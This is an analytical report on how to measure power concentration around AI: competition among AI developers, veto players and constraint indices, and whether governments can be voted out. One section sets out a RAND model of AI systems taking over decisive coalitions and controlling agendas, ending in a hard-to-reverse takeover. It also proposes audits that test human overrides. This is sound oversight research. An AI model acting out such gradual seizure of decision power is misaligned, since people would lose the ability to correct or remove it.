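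Growth can help newcomers. Baumol proved that a growing market may expose even the cheapest producer, provided that building in bulk saves money. Imagine a company that needs one data centre now and three later. One costs $10 billion, two built together cost $16 billion and three built together cost $20 billion, so the company spends $26 billion in all. Let p₁ and p₂ be its revenue per data centre, in billions, in the two periods. To recover its costs it needs

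p₁ + 3p₂ ≥ 26.

To deter a rival that builds one data centre at the start and never expands, it also needs

p₁ + p₂ ≤ 10.

Subtracting gives 2p₂ ≥ 16, so p₂ must be at least 8 and second-period revenue at least 24. But a rival could then build three data centres at once for 20 and undercut the company. This example ignores running costs and assumes the company keeps its price when the rival arrives. In practice, a company that has already paid for its data centres would probably cut its price, since it cannot recover that money either way.

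### Who has entered and who has moved up

The simplest measure is the number of developers each year that come within six months of the frontier for the first time. Amazon is the only developer added between the May and December 2026 counts, and it was already one of the five largest owners of AI compute. Its entry is therefore weak evidence that a firm without such resources could follow. Moonshot is a better example, since it reached this group with far less training compute than some American companies that it overtook. An entry count should therefore list start-ups separately from large companies entering from neighbouring markets. It should also record whether entrants win paying customers, because good test scores do not guarantee sales.

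Another measure is how often the leader changes. OpenAI led Epoch AI's capability ranking in May 2026, and Anthropic set the record in November. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) already put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI commercially in June, largely because of its early focus on business customers. Axios said the lead might not last, as Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. But this measure would also be high if two companies kept swapping places and no third could join them.

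Anthropic's revenue growth is the most striking evidence that positions can still change. Its revenue rose from $1,382 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $16,956 million a year later, according to a stock market filing described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). However, much of this growth may have come without taking revenue from competitors. The company's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. If that rate applied to all of its revenue, they would account for about $12 billion of the $17 billion.

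Market shares show displacement better than revenue does. The part of the market that has changed hands is half the sum of the absolute changes in all firms' shares. If three firms go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 50% and 20%, a fifth of the market has changed hands, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which measures concentration, stays at 3,800.

Accounting differences make revenue shares hard to calculate for AI companies. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) notes that Anthropic reports revenue before deducting its partners' cut, which inflates its figures relative to companies that report net revenue. If the marketplaces handle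 40% of sales and keep a fifth of that amount, gross reporting makes revenue look almost 9% higher. Shares calculated from a mix of gross and net figures could therefore show a change in market position that didn't occur.

### Margins and prices

In a contestable market, profits should stay close to the normal return on capital. Anthropic's operating results for 2026 fluctuate too much to test this.

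| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ million) | Operating result ($ million) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,731 | −1,667 | −35% |
| Second | 11,555 | 974 | 8% |
| Third | 16,956 | −567 | −3% |

The third-quarter loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the charge, the margin would have been about 8% again. The figures will also become harder to compare over time, because Anthropic is leasing more equipment directly and can spread the cost over several years.

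A company's margin may be low because rivals are holding prices down, or because it is spending heavily now on a position that will let it charge more later. The profit on serving existing customers, before the cost of developing new models, would help distinguish the two. Strauss and O'Reilly object that Anthropic's filing omits the figures needed to calculate it. AI companies bill mostly by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes, but Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens it sells or its revenue and cost per token. American oil and gas producers have to publish the equivalent figures for each barrel.

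Prices are easier to observe. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) describes aggressive price competition among model developers as the performance gaps between their models shrink. The usual measure is the price of a fixed level of capability, such as the cost of completing a set of programming tasks to a given standard. A fall in this price helps customers but is weak evidence that new firms can challenge the leaders, since even a monopolist lowers its prices when its costs drop fast enough.

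A better measure is how much more buyers pay for the best model than for the cheapest one no more than six months behind, which could be called the frontier premium. If many buyers pay five times as much for the best model, they do not regard the cheaper one as a substitute. The comparison should use the cost of a finished task, because some models need many more tokens than others for the same work.

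### What a newcomer cannot get back

Anthropic has committed to pay about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades under purchase agreements and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside that total. The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

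Moonshot's progress shows that a firm can enter the market without this, but long commitments give Anthropic an advantage over newcomers. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on the donation charge and on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. A newcomer that wants to be able to leave cheaply has to pay the higher short-notice rate, so it cannot produce as cheaply as an established company with multi-year contracts. Under Baumol's definition, entry is free only if newcomers have no such cost disadvantage.

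Commitments also affect how an established company responds to a challenger. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases aircraft and has to pay for them even when seats are empty. A company in that position would rather cut its prices than leave capacity idle, and a newcomer that expects this has less reason to enter.

A company that enters the AI market and fails can recover some of its spending, at least for now. SpaceXAI has fallen behind the frontier but can rent its data centres to others, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a reported contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month. The company loses whatever it could not get back by reselling or subletting its equipment, including the money spent on training a model that nobody wants. Rental rates and second-hand prices for AI chips would help to track this loss, and a slump in either would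 make entry riskier even if the price of new chips stayed the same.

### Rivals as suppliers, distributors and shareholders

The companies best placed to help Anthropic are also its competitors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers while developing models themselves. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone is $121.3 billion. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, formerly the top antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products through prices, bundling or access to compute. Anthropic does not disclose how much it earns through each cloud company, so outsiders cannot tell how badly the loss of one would hurt it.

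Shareholdings seem to give these partners less power. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". The founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust will elect most of the board. This supports counting Anthropic separately from Google when calculating the HHI. But a supplier can influence a customer without votes if the customer can't get that much compute elsewhere.

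Acquisitions can remove challengers or give an established company control over something challengers need. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform through which developers distribute open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Bologa reports that the Department of Justice is examining whether the deal could tie the platform's users to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other companies' hardware.

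The EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU turnover above €250 million. Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million, so this purchase would not normally be reviewed. Nvidia's earlier purchase of the Israeli start-up Run:ai was also below the threshold, but the EU reviewed it. Nvidia has challenged that review, and the EU's highest court is due to rule in December 2026. An indicator based on reviewed mergers would miss many deals of this kind. The price paid is a better criterion than the target's turnover, since a promising challenger may have hardly any sales.

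### What competition authorities have found

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The FTC said the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. The staff warned that the partnerships could reduce other developers' access to compute and skilled engineers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, added that such deals can tie developers to their partners.

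These were possible effects, not findings that anyone had broken the law. Two of the commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, supported the report only in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson became chairman days later, and in August Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. American authorities have since turned to particular companies. Besides the Hugging Face inquiry, the FTC is reportedly investigating whether the chip designer Arm is using its control of essential processor designs to gain an advantage in data centre chips.

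The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same three partnerships and concluded in 2024 and early 2025 that none qualified for a merger investigation. It found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. In July 2025 a separate British inquiry into cloud services recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

The EU went further on December 8, 2026, when the European Commission made Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure the first cloud services subject to its Digital Markets Act (Kirkwood, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft must make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between software services offered on their clouds, or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Neither service met the law's numerical thresholds, according to The News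 International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission relied on a broader assessment that included the difficulty of switching (Data Governance Signal, *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*). A further inquiry into whether the law suits cloud computing is still open.

The Commission opened its investigations on November 18, 2025, and the companies must comply within six months of its decision. The whole process will take almost 19 months, even without a court challenge. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 12 months, so the market the new rules govern may look quite different from the one the Commission investigated.

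### If the boom ends

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a collapse in AI investment could strengthen the leading companies. In a bust like those that hit the railroads, dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first.

Anthropic's commitments show how this could happen. Its five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom are worth $161 billion, or about $32 billion a year on average, which is nearly half of its annualized third-quarter revenue. If revenue fell sharply, Anthropic would still owe the payments, and the most likely rescuers would be companies with large profits from other businesses. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the big cloud companies can absorb short-term losses and are well placed to gain in the long run.

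A bust could also help newcomers by putting cheap equipment on the market. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that the benefits would probably spread less widely than after earlier busts, but that open-weight models could remain as a basis for later innovation. If the companies that already own most of the world's AI compute buy the data centres of failed companies, cheap equipment will do little to help newcomers compete. These purchases will be difficult to undo by the time they appear in merger statistics, but the ratio of fixed commitments to revenue would give an earlier warning.

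### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four scenarios based on how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. The last column below adds what the frontier premium should look like in each scenario.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Where the gains go | Frontier premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Applications and distribution | Low in most fields |
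| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Infrastructure, with openings for applications | Low in most fields |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general use | Low | Firms with valuable data in their own field | High in some fields, with different leaders |
| Big AI | No | High | A few very large companies | High in most fields, with the same leaders |

Gahntz thinks only the Big AI scenario would justify the leading developers' current valuations. Compute and chip providers do well in all four scenarios, each of which carries a risk of excessive concentration somewhere in the industry. Even in the Generic AI scenario, where many companies could build good models, they might all depend on a few cloud providers.

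The frontier premium, measured separately for fields such as programming, medicine and law, would probably be the first measure to distinguish these scenarios. Prices can change within days, whereas entry counts and revenue shares need a year or more to show a trend. The premium cannot distinguish Generic AI from Brent Crude AI, since models are interchangeable in both. To tell those two apart, observers would need to know how much the latest successful entrants spent and how much of it they could have recovered.

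A low premium could be misleading if the leaders were selling below cost to drive out challengers, so it needs checking against their margins. The current evidence is mixed. Open-weight models are only a few months behind on tests, which fits the scenarios with interchangeable models. But they did much worse when Epoch AI tried them on its own work, and Anthropic's customers have greatly increased their spending despite cheaper alternatives. For demanding business tasks, the market currently looks closer to Big AI than to Generic AI.

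## How many people and institutions can still say no?

Competition between suppliers protects people mainly as customers. Many decisions about AI are not purchases, such as whether the police may use it to choose suspects. In those decisions, people are protected by somebody else's power to refuse. Political scientists have counted the people and institutions with this power for decades, mostly to explain why some governments change policy more easily than others.

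### Veto players

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A new law in Greece needs only parliament's approval, while one in the United States needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override the president's veto.

The number of veto players matters less than how far apart their preferences are. Suppose AI decides 50% of a welfare agency's claims, and the president would like 60% and the lower chamber 90%. The president prefers anything between 50% and 70% to the present share, and the chamber prefers anything above 50%, so they can agree on any increase up to 70%. Adding a senate that wants 80% would make no difference, because it would accept everything the other two accept. A senate that wants 40% would block every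 increase, and since the other two would block every cut, the share would stay at 50%.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) uses the term "absorption" for cases where a body adds no constraint because its preferred policy lies between those of existing veto players. The simplest example is a body that always agrees with another. To count veto players, analysts first list the institutions whose consent the constitution requires. They then replace a chamber with its governing parties if the same coalition always forms the majority, and finally remove every player that the others absorb.

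The second step can raise the number of veto players. If five parties each hold a fifth of the seats and any three can pass a law, the parliament is a single veto player with many possible majorities. Once three of the parties form a lasting coalition, each of them has a veto and fewer changes can pass. By contrast, the European Union removed its member governments' individual vetoes on many subjects in 1987, when the Single European Act replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting. Within five years, the governments had passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market.

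### The same vetoes protect mistakes

Tsebelis declines to call policy stability good or bad, because that depends on whether one likes the policy. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the usual view in political science, that more veto players make a country's commitments more credible but its policies harder to adapt. The management scholar Witold Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, gives German labour law and Brazilian public finance as cases where checks and balances locked in bad policies. Poland is a more recent example. A coalition that took office after the 2023 election set out to restore democratic institutions, but Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, found that some of the previous government's changes were hard to undo, and Poland was still less democratic in 2025 than in 2015.

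To see when extra vetoes help, suppose several bodies decide independently, and each approves a harmful change with probability 0.5 and, once the harm is visible, approves its repeal with probability 0.8. They get one attempt at repeal.

| Bodies that must agree | Harmful change passes | Repeal passes | Change passes and stays | Change stays if it never needed approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
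| 3 | 13% | 51% | 6% | 49% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 2% | 67% |

Extra vetoes reduce the risk of a lasting mistake if the veto players must approve the change before it happens. The last column covers changes that nobody voted on. If thousands of offices adopt AI tools one at a time, no parliament has to approve the result, but removing the tools may take a law that every veto player must support. A ruler who acts by emergency decree can also make a change without the veto players' approval that may need their support to undo. Much of the AI transition could happen this way, so a high veto count is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary legislation.

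An indicator therefore needs to count, for each arrangement, both how many people or institutions can stop the next step and how many must agree to reverse the last one. The rules can change the second number without changing the first. For example, if a law authorising an AI system expires after three years unless all three bodies renew it, any one of them can end the arrangement by refusing to renew it. With the probabilities above, this raises the chance of removing a harmful system from 51% to 99%.

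### Indices of constraint on rulers

The oldest widely used measure is the Polity project's executive-constraints scale. It runs from 1, where nothing regularly limits the ruler, to 7, where a legislature or another body has at least as much power as the executive. Coders look for evidence that other institutions limit the ruler in practice, and that evidence takes time to accumulate. Henisz found that when Peru, the Philippines, South Africa and South Korea changed their institutions, Polity's scores changed up to five years later or not at all.

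Henisz's own political constraints index moved in the same year, because he derives it from the structure of government. He treats policy as a line from 0 to 1. The current policy and the policy each body prefers fall on the line at random, so on average they are evenly spaced. With an executive and one chamber there are three points, at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and six possible orders. In two of these the current policy lies between the two bodies. Any move would then displease one of them, and Henisz scores the constraint as 1. In the other four, both want to move in the same direction and can agree on half of the line, so the constraint is 1/2. The average is

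(2 × 1 + 4 × 1/2) / 6 = 2/3.

All of Henisz's values for an executive facing n independent veto players, with n at least 1, fit the formula

score = 1 − 4/((n + 2)(n + 3)).

| Independent veto players besides the executive | Score | Room for agreed change (1 − score) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

A country's score falls by only 0.24 when it loses three of its four vetoes, but by 0.67 when it loses the last one. An alarm set at 0.5 would not go off until the ruler had no independent opponent left. Part of the final drop comes from a separate rule. Henisz gives an unchecked ruler 0 instead of the formula's 0.33, reasoning that such a ruler can always have exactly the policy it wants.

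The same data can give an earlier warning if charted as proportional changes. The room for agreed change grows three and a half times as the number of vetoes falls from four to one, which is hard to overlook on such a chart. A plain count would also help. *Measures of Political Risk* (2016) describes a rival World Bank index that rises by the same amount with each additional veto, so the loss of the first is as visible as the loss of the last.

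Few legislatures are wholly independent of the executive or wholly obedient to it, so Henisz adjusts the score for party control. F is the probability that two legislators picked at random belong to different parties. With one chamber, the score is F × 2/3 if the executive's party controls it and (1 − F) × 2/3 if the opposition does. Henisz reasons that a divided majority is harder for a leader to manage and a divided opposition is easier to defeat. In Guyana in 1990, the president's party held 42 of 53 seats, F was 0.35 and the score was 0.24. After an election gave another president a narrower majority, F was 0.55 and the score was 0.37.

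In two-party systems, this adjustment can make the score almost the same whether the president's party or its opponents control the legislature, though most observers would consider losing the legislature a serious check on a president. If the parties hold 55% and 45% of the seats, F is about 0.495, and the score is 0.33 when the president's party has the majority and 0.34 when its opponents do. *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (Henisz, 2015) gives the version for two chambers, which uses 0.8 in place of 2/3. For the United States, the result is about 0.40 both at the start of 2025, when each party controlled one chamber, and a year later, when Republicans held both chambers and the presidency.

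The treatment of courts changes scores even more. One version of the index assumes that any court with effective veto power is independent, while another checks who appointed the judges. Malaysia's average score for 1990–94 was 0.71 in the first version and 0.13 in the second, and the United Kingdom's was 0.74 and 0.29. Polity gave Malaysia 7 out of 7 in 1994. Malaysia's government therefore looked either tightly constrained or almost free, depending on whether its courts were counted as independent.

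### What the experts at V-Dem see

V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country how its institutions behave. According to V-Dem, five or more experts typically rate each indicator. A statistical model combines their ratings, allowing for some experts being stricter than others, and the result comes with a range of uncertainty. The judicial constraints index combines ratings of whether the executive respects the constitution, whether the government complies with the high court and other courts, and how independent the high court and lower courts are. The legislative index covers whether the legislature questions officials and investigates the executive in practice, whether opposition parties can exercise oversight, and whether other bodies, such as auditors, also exercise it.

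The United States' legislative score fell from 0.86 in 2024 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in more than a century. Nord and colleagues call this a loss of one third, though the drop is 29%. They write that Congress gave up much of its control over legislation, spending and oversight to the president. The judicial score fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Worldwide, legislative constraints weakened substantially in 21 countries between 2015 and 2025 and strengthened in four.

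A formula based on chambers and seats shows no change in 2025, because no amendment took away any of Congress's powers, but V-Dem's score drops by a quarter of the scale. V-Dem's measure is closer to what matters for reversibility, but it relies on experts' judgement, and some researchers dispute how far that can be trusted. The scores also lag, because they describe the situation on December 31 and came out the following March. A change in January 2025 therefore appeared in them about 14 months later.

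A sensible approach would track both formal changes and expert ratings. Formal changes, such as a law that strips a court of jurisdiction, can be recorded on the day they take effect. Expert ratings then help show whether the remaining powers still work.

### Decisive coalitions

None of these indices accounts for AI systems. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, does so using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can settle a decision whatever the others do. It is minimal if it would lose that power as soon as any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking which coalitions are decisive, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

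Suppose AI systems gradually take over seats on a board of nine that decides by majority. Any five members form a minimal coalition, and there are 126 ways to choose five from nine.

| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions of humans only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 56 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 105 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 120 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 125 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 125 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 120 | 6 |

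Once AIs hold five seats, they can form a decisive coalition without humans, and the four remaining people can neither pass nor block anything by themselves. The share of coalitions made up only of humans falls well before then, to 44% with the first AI seat and to 5% with the third, when people still have a two-to-one majority. Henisz's index, by contrast, barely moves until the end. The size of the minimal coalition stays at five throughout, so it gives no warning.

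Under a two-thirds rule, as AI systems gain seats, people lose the power to repeal decisions before they lose the power to block them. A nine-member body needs six votes to decide anything. Once AI systems hold four seats, the five humans can no longer repeal an earlier decision without help from an AI member, but they can still block new ones until AI systems hold six seats. A monitor who checked only whether humans could still block decisions would miss the earlier loss of the power to repeal them.

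Moon and Boudreaux call this kind of change AI enfranchisement. A second pathway, human disenfranchisement, leaves fewer people in the process. If the board shrank from nine people to three, the minimal coalition would fall from five to two, so the coalition's size is the useful measure here. The third pathway is agenda control, in which an AI system chooses which options reach the people who decide. Suppose a system reduces 20 proposals to three and nine human directors vote on those. None of the counts in the table would show a problem, although the directors could not choose any of the 17 discarded proposals and might not know they existed. To detect this, someone would have to keep the discarded options and let people examine a random sample.

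The end state in the model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. This condition alone is too broad, because a nine-person board that needs unanimity to change anything also has only one minimal coalition for making changes, all nine members, and each of them has a veto. The end state is alarming when the coalition is small and includes no people, so the three metrics have to be read together. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux argues that such a state would be hard to leave because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from many institutions at once would be costly.

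A director who always follows an AI system's recommendations in effect gives it a vote, even though few organisations are likely to give software a formal one soon. If five directors all follow the same system, it determines the outcome. Boudreaux suggests measuring how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how wide the system's authority is. The override rate is ambiguous on its own, since officials who reject 1% of recommendations may be rubber-stamping them or may have an excellent system. Managers can find out which by inserting recommendations they know are wrong. The human veto is real if officials catch 45 out of 50 of these, but mostly a formality if they catch only five.

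RAND is developing "agency audits" along these lines. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in fields such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. So far they have a framework but no historical data series. Before anyone can fill in such a table, someone has to find out who really makes the decisions in each institution.

### Who can say no to a decision about AI?

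At AI companies, a formal count of who can say no can be too high or too low. Anthropic's founders hold a narrow majority of the votes on general matters, so they will decide those matters if they vote together. The independent trust adds a check only where it would choose different board members than the founders would. OpenAI's board had undisputed authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within days, and most of the directors were gone. The board turned out to need the consent of employees, who had no formal veto.

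A legislature can bind all the AI companies in a country at once, but its members have to act together. Courts need only a plaintiff and a law to apply, which makes them quicker to use against a single decision, though they depend on the government to obey. In the United States, the president also acquired an informal veto over AI companies in 2026. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Although the order disclaims any licensing requirement, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month, and OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its own at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the arrangement works as a licensing system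 in practice.

In practice the framework adds at least one veto player, although it adds none on paper. It may make a dangerous release easier to stop, but it does not constrain the executive, and it gives the president something to withhold from companies that refuse other requests. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders cannot tell which officials have to agree or what would change their minds. This is about the worst case for a count of vetoes, because the power exists but has no published rules.

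Suppliers can refuse governments, too. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic could withhold its own models but could not stop the department from obtaining AI elsewhere. How far the limits Anthropic wanted still apply depends on the wording of OpenAI's contract and on who checks that the department complies.

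A supplier is a veto player only if the customer has no alternative. A refusal is therefore less likely to hold as the number of suppliers grows, as is a joint withdrawal of a dangerous system, and a government that uses open-weight models needs no supplier's permission. Punishing a company that refuses may also make other companies less willing to refuse. An indicator of supplier vetoes should therefore record contract terms and retaliation as well as the number of suppliers. Soldiers and officials can also block an order by refusing to carry it out, and replacing them with AI removes this veto, which no constitution lists.

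### Vetoes that are used, unused and avoided

Henisz warns that a body with a constitutional right to veto may not use it now, even if it has done so before. Frequent vetoes also do not prove that a body is strong. A government that expects a court to strike down a surveillance system may never propose it, so an effective court may have no vetoes on record, just like a submissive one. To tell them apart, observers can look for proposals that ministers withdrew or amended after objections, and for cases where a body blocked something the government badly wanted and the government complied.

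Even when someone uses a veto, it can fail if others can reach the same result another way. In France in the 1980s, President Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances from a parliamentary majority of the opposing camp. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which did not need his agreement. Nord and colleagues report that after the US Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs, he imposed a new 10% global tariff under a different legal provision.

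The number of approvals that matters is therefore the number needed on the easiest route. If a ministry can deploy an AI system through a law that needs three approvals, a regulation that needs two or a procurement contract that needs only the minister's signature, only the minister has to agree. Even the easiest way to reverse the deployment may be much harder, for example if the contract runs for ten years and parliament has to approve the money to cancel it. For a few dozen important AI systems, analysts could list the routes to deployment and reversal, along with the approvals each route needs, and update the lists whenever the law or the contract changes. Such a register would depend far less on expert opinion than V-Dem's scores do, and it could show a new shortcut months before anyone used it.

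## Can governments still be voted out?

Few citizens can veto how their government uses AI, but in a democracy they can vote the government out together. Electoral contestability is the actual chance that a government loses an election and leaves office if most voters want it gone. It equals p × q, where p is the probability that such a government loses the count and q is the probability that it leaves after losing. A country with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9 therefore scores 0.72. The measure is conditional on what voters want because a popular government can win for decades without making itself hard to remove.

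A biased electoral map or a captured press lowers p, while control of the army or the courts lowers q. After Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the opposition published tally sheets from most voting machines showing that it had won easily, but President Maduro stayed in office.

### Five candidate measures

| Measure | What it misses if rulers entrench themselves but still hold elections |
|---|---|
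| How often incumbents lose | Anything that happens between elections, and whether a winner was popular or protected |
| How close results are | Electoral maps that turn a narrow defeat in votes into a safe majority of seats |
| Opposition access to media and money | Private pressure on media owners and donors |
| Control of election administration | Loyalists appointed under unchanged rules |
| Acceptance of defeat | Everything, until the government loses |

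The rate at which incumbents lose elections is the easiest indicator to record, but it reveals a problem very late. Incumbents almost never lost in the early nineteenth century and lost about a third of elections in the 2000s. At the 2000s rate, a government facing perfectly fair elections would still win three in a row about 30% of the time. Three straight wins, which take twelve years with four-year terms, are therefore weak evidence that voters can no longer remove a government.

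The closeness of an election is a more useful indicator when it takes the electoral map into account. If a government can keep its majority of seats with 47% of the vote against 53%, the opposition needs a lead of more than six points, so a 51–49 result only looks competitive. Analysts can estimate the required lead from past results as soon as boundaries change. Only 4% of the 568 political scientists surveyed for Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) thought that US district boundaries did not favour one party.

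Media access and election administration can also change well before polling day, but measuring these changes usually requires expert judgement. Nord and colleagues list 44 countries that are becoming less democratic. Media bias towards incumbents has grown in 25 of them, and election authorities have lost autonomy in 25, including Hungary.

Voters' trust in the count is a poor guide to whether losers will accept defeat, because it depends partly on who voters expect to win. Between early 2026 and July, the share of Republicans confident in the national count fell from 70% to 58%, while the share of Democrats rose from 55% to 66%. Bright Line Watch suggests that the Democrats' improving chances of winning Congress were one reason for these shifts. Whether losing candidates concede is a more informative indicator, although it can be recorded only after the vote.

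### Has democracy declined, or have experts become gloomier?

V-Dem's expert ratings show democracy weakening in many countries. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned how much of this weakening was real. They report in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that measures of electoral competition have not declined over the past decade, and that none of their critics disputes this.

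Little and Meng's data run from about 1980 to 2020. The rate at which ruling parties lose has stayed roughly constant since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted terms 234 times. They made 60 serious attempts to evade the limit and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. Governments have jailed more journalists since the early 2000s but killings have declined. Little and Meng suspect that growing media coverage of democratic decline has made experts judge more harshly. They also ask why, if leaders have weakened citizens' rights, those leaders are not staying in power longer.

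V-Dem's researchers replied that a general change of mood among its experts should have lowered scores almost everywhere. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues found that scores clearly fell in 32 countries between 2012 and 2022, clearly rose in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100 (*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*). V-Dem's experts can revise their old ratings, but fewer than 1.4% had done so since 2019, and those who did were not systematically more pessimistic.

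They also criticised the index that Little and Meng built from 12 observable indicators. It gave China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, because China had term limits on paper and data for most other indicators were missing. Data were also more likely to be missing for countries where V-Dem's ratings showed democracy declining. Little and Meng answer that they meant the index only for global averages. That is a reasonable defence of their paper, but it means the index can't serve as a warning about a particular country.

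Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) have since tested the charge of bias more directly in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts and asked a random half about global democracy before asking about their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the half asked about global democracy first rated their own country's trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.11 to 0.02). Oddly, the question about global democracy made experts significantly gloomier about trends in local restaurants, by 0.08.

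The result is evidence against a large bias but does not rule out a modest one, since the interval includes a drop of a tenth of the scale. One survey question is also a much weaker influence than ten years of alarming headlines. American experts have a record of pessimism, and Bright Line Watch corrects for it when using their forecasts. In July 2026, 41% of its experts described the United States as having unfairly tilted elections and weak checks on power. Four months later, the governing party lost both houses of Congress. This does not prove those experts wrong, since a party can lose a tilted election and the presidency is not at stake in a midterm.

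A simple calculation suggests that the two sides' findings are compatible. Suppose incumbents normally lose a third of the time in each of 180 countries. If that chance halved in the 32 countries where V-Dem saw a decline and rose by half in the 11 that improved, the worldwide loss rate would fall only from 33.3% to 31.4%. With one election per country, chance alone could move the rate by about seven points either way, so a drop this small would go unnoticed. Stable turnover is therefore good evidence against a worldwide collapse of electoral competition, but very weak evidence about the few dozen countries where rulers may be entrenching themselves.

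A ruler could hold elections on schedule while having allies buy the television stations and filling the election commission with loyalists. Observable measures would barely change, because several parties would still compete and the constitution would still contain term limits. Expert ratings would probably fall within a year or two, but they would not show whether the government could still lose. A third method is to record individual events, such as a law restricting the press. This dates each step but relies on reporters whom the ruler may have silenced. Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to these methods, adds that event data are hard to combine into comparisons between countries.

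Averages of election quality can also leave out the worst cases. Nord and colleagues report that V-Dem's clean-elections index has been roughly flat worldwide over the past decade, but the average covers only countries where elections are still on course. When a military junta cancels elections, its country drops out of the average, which may then rise.

### What low scores meant in Poland and Hungary

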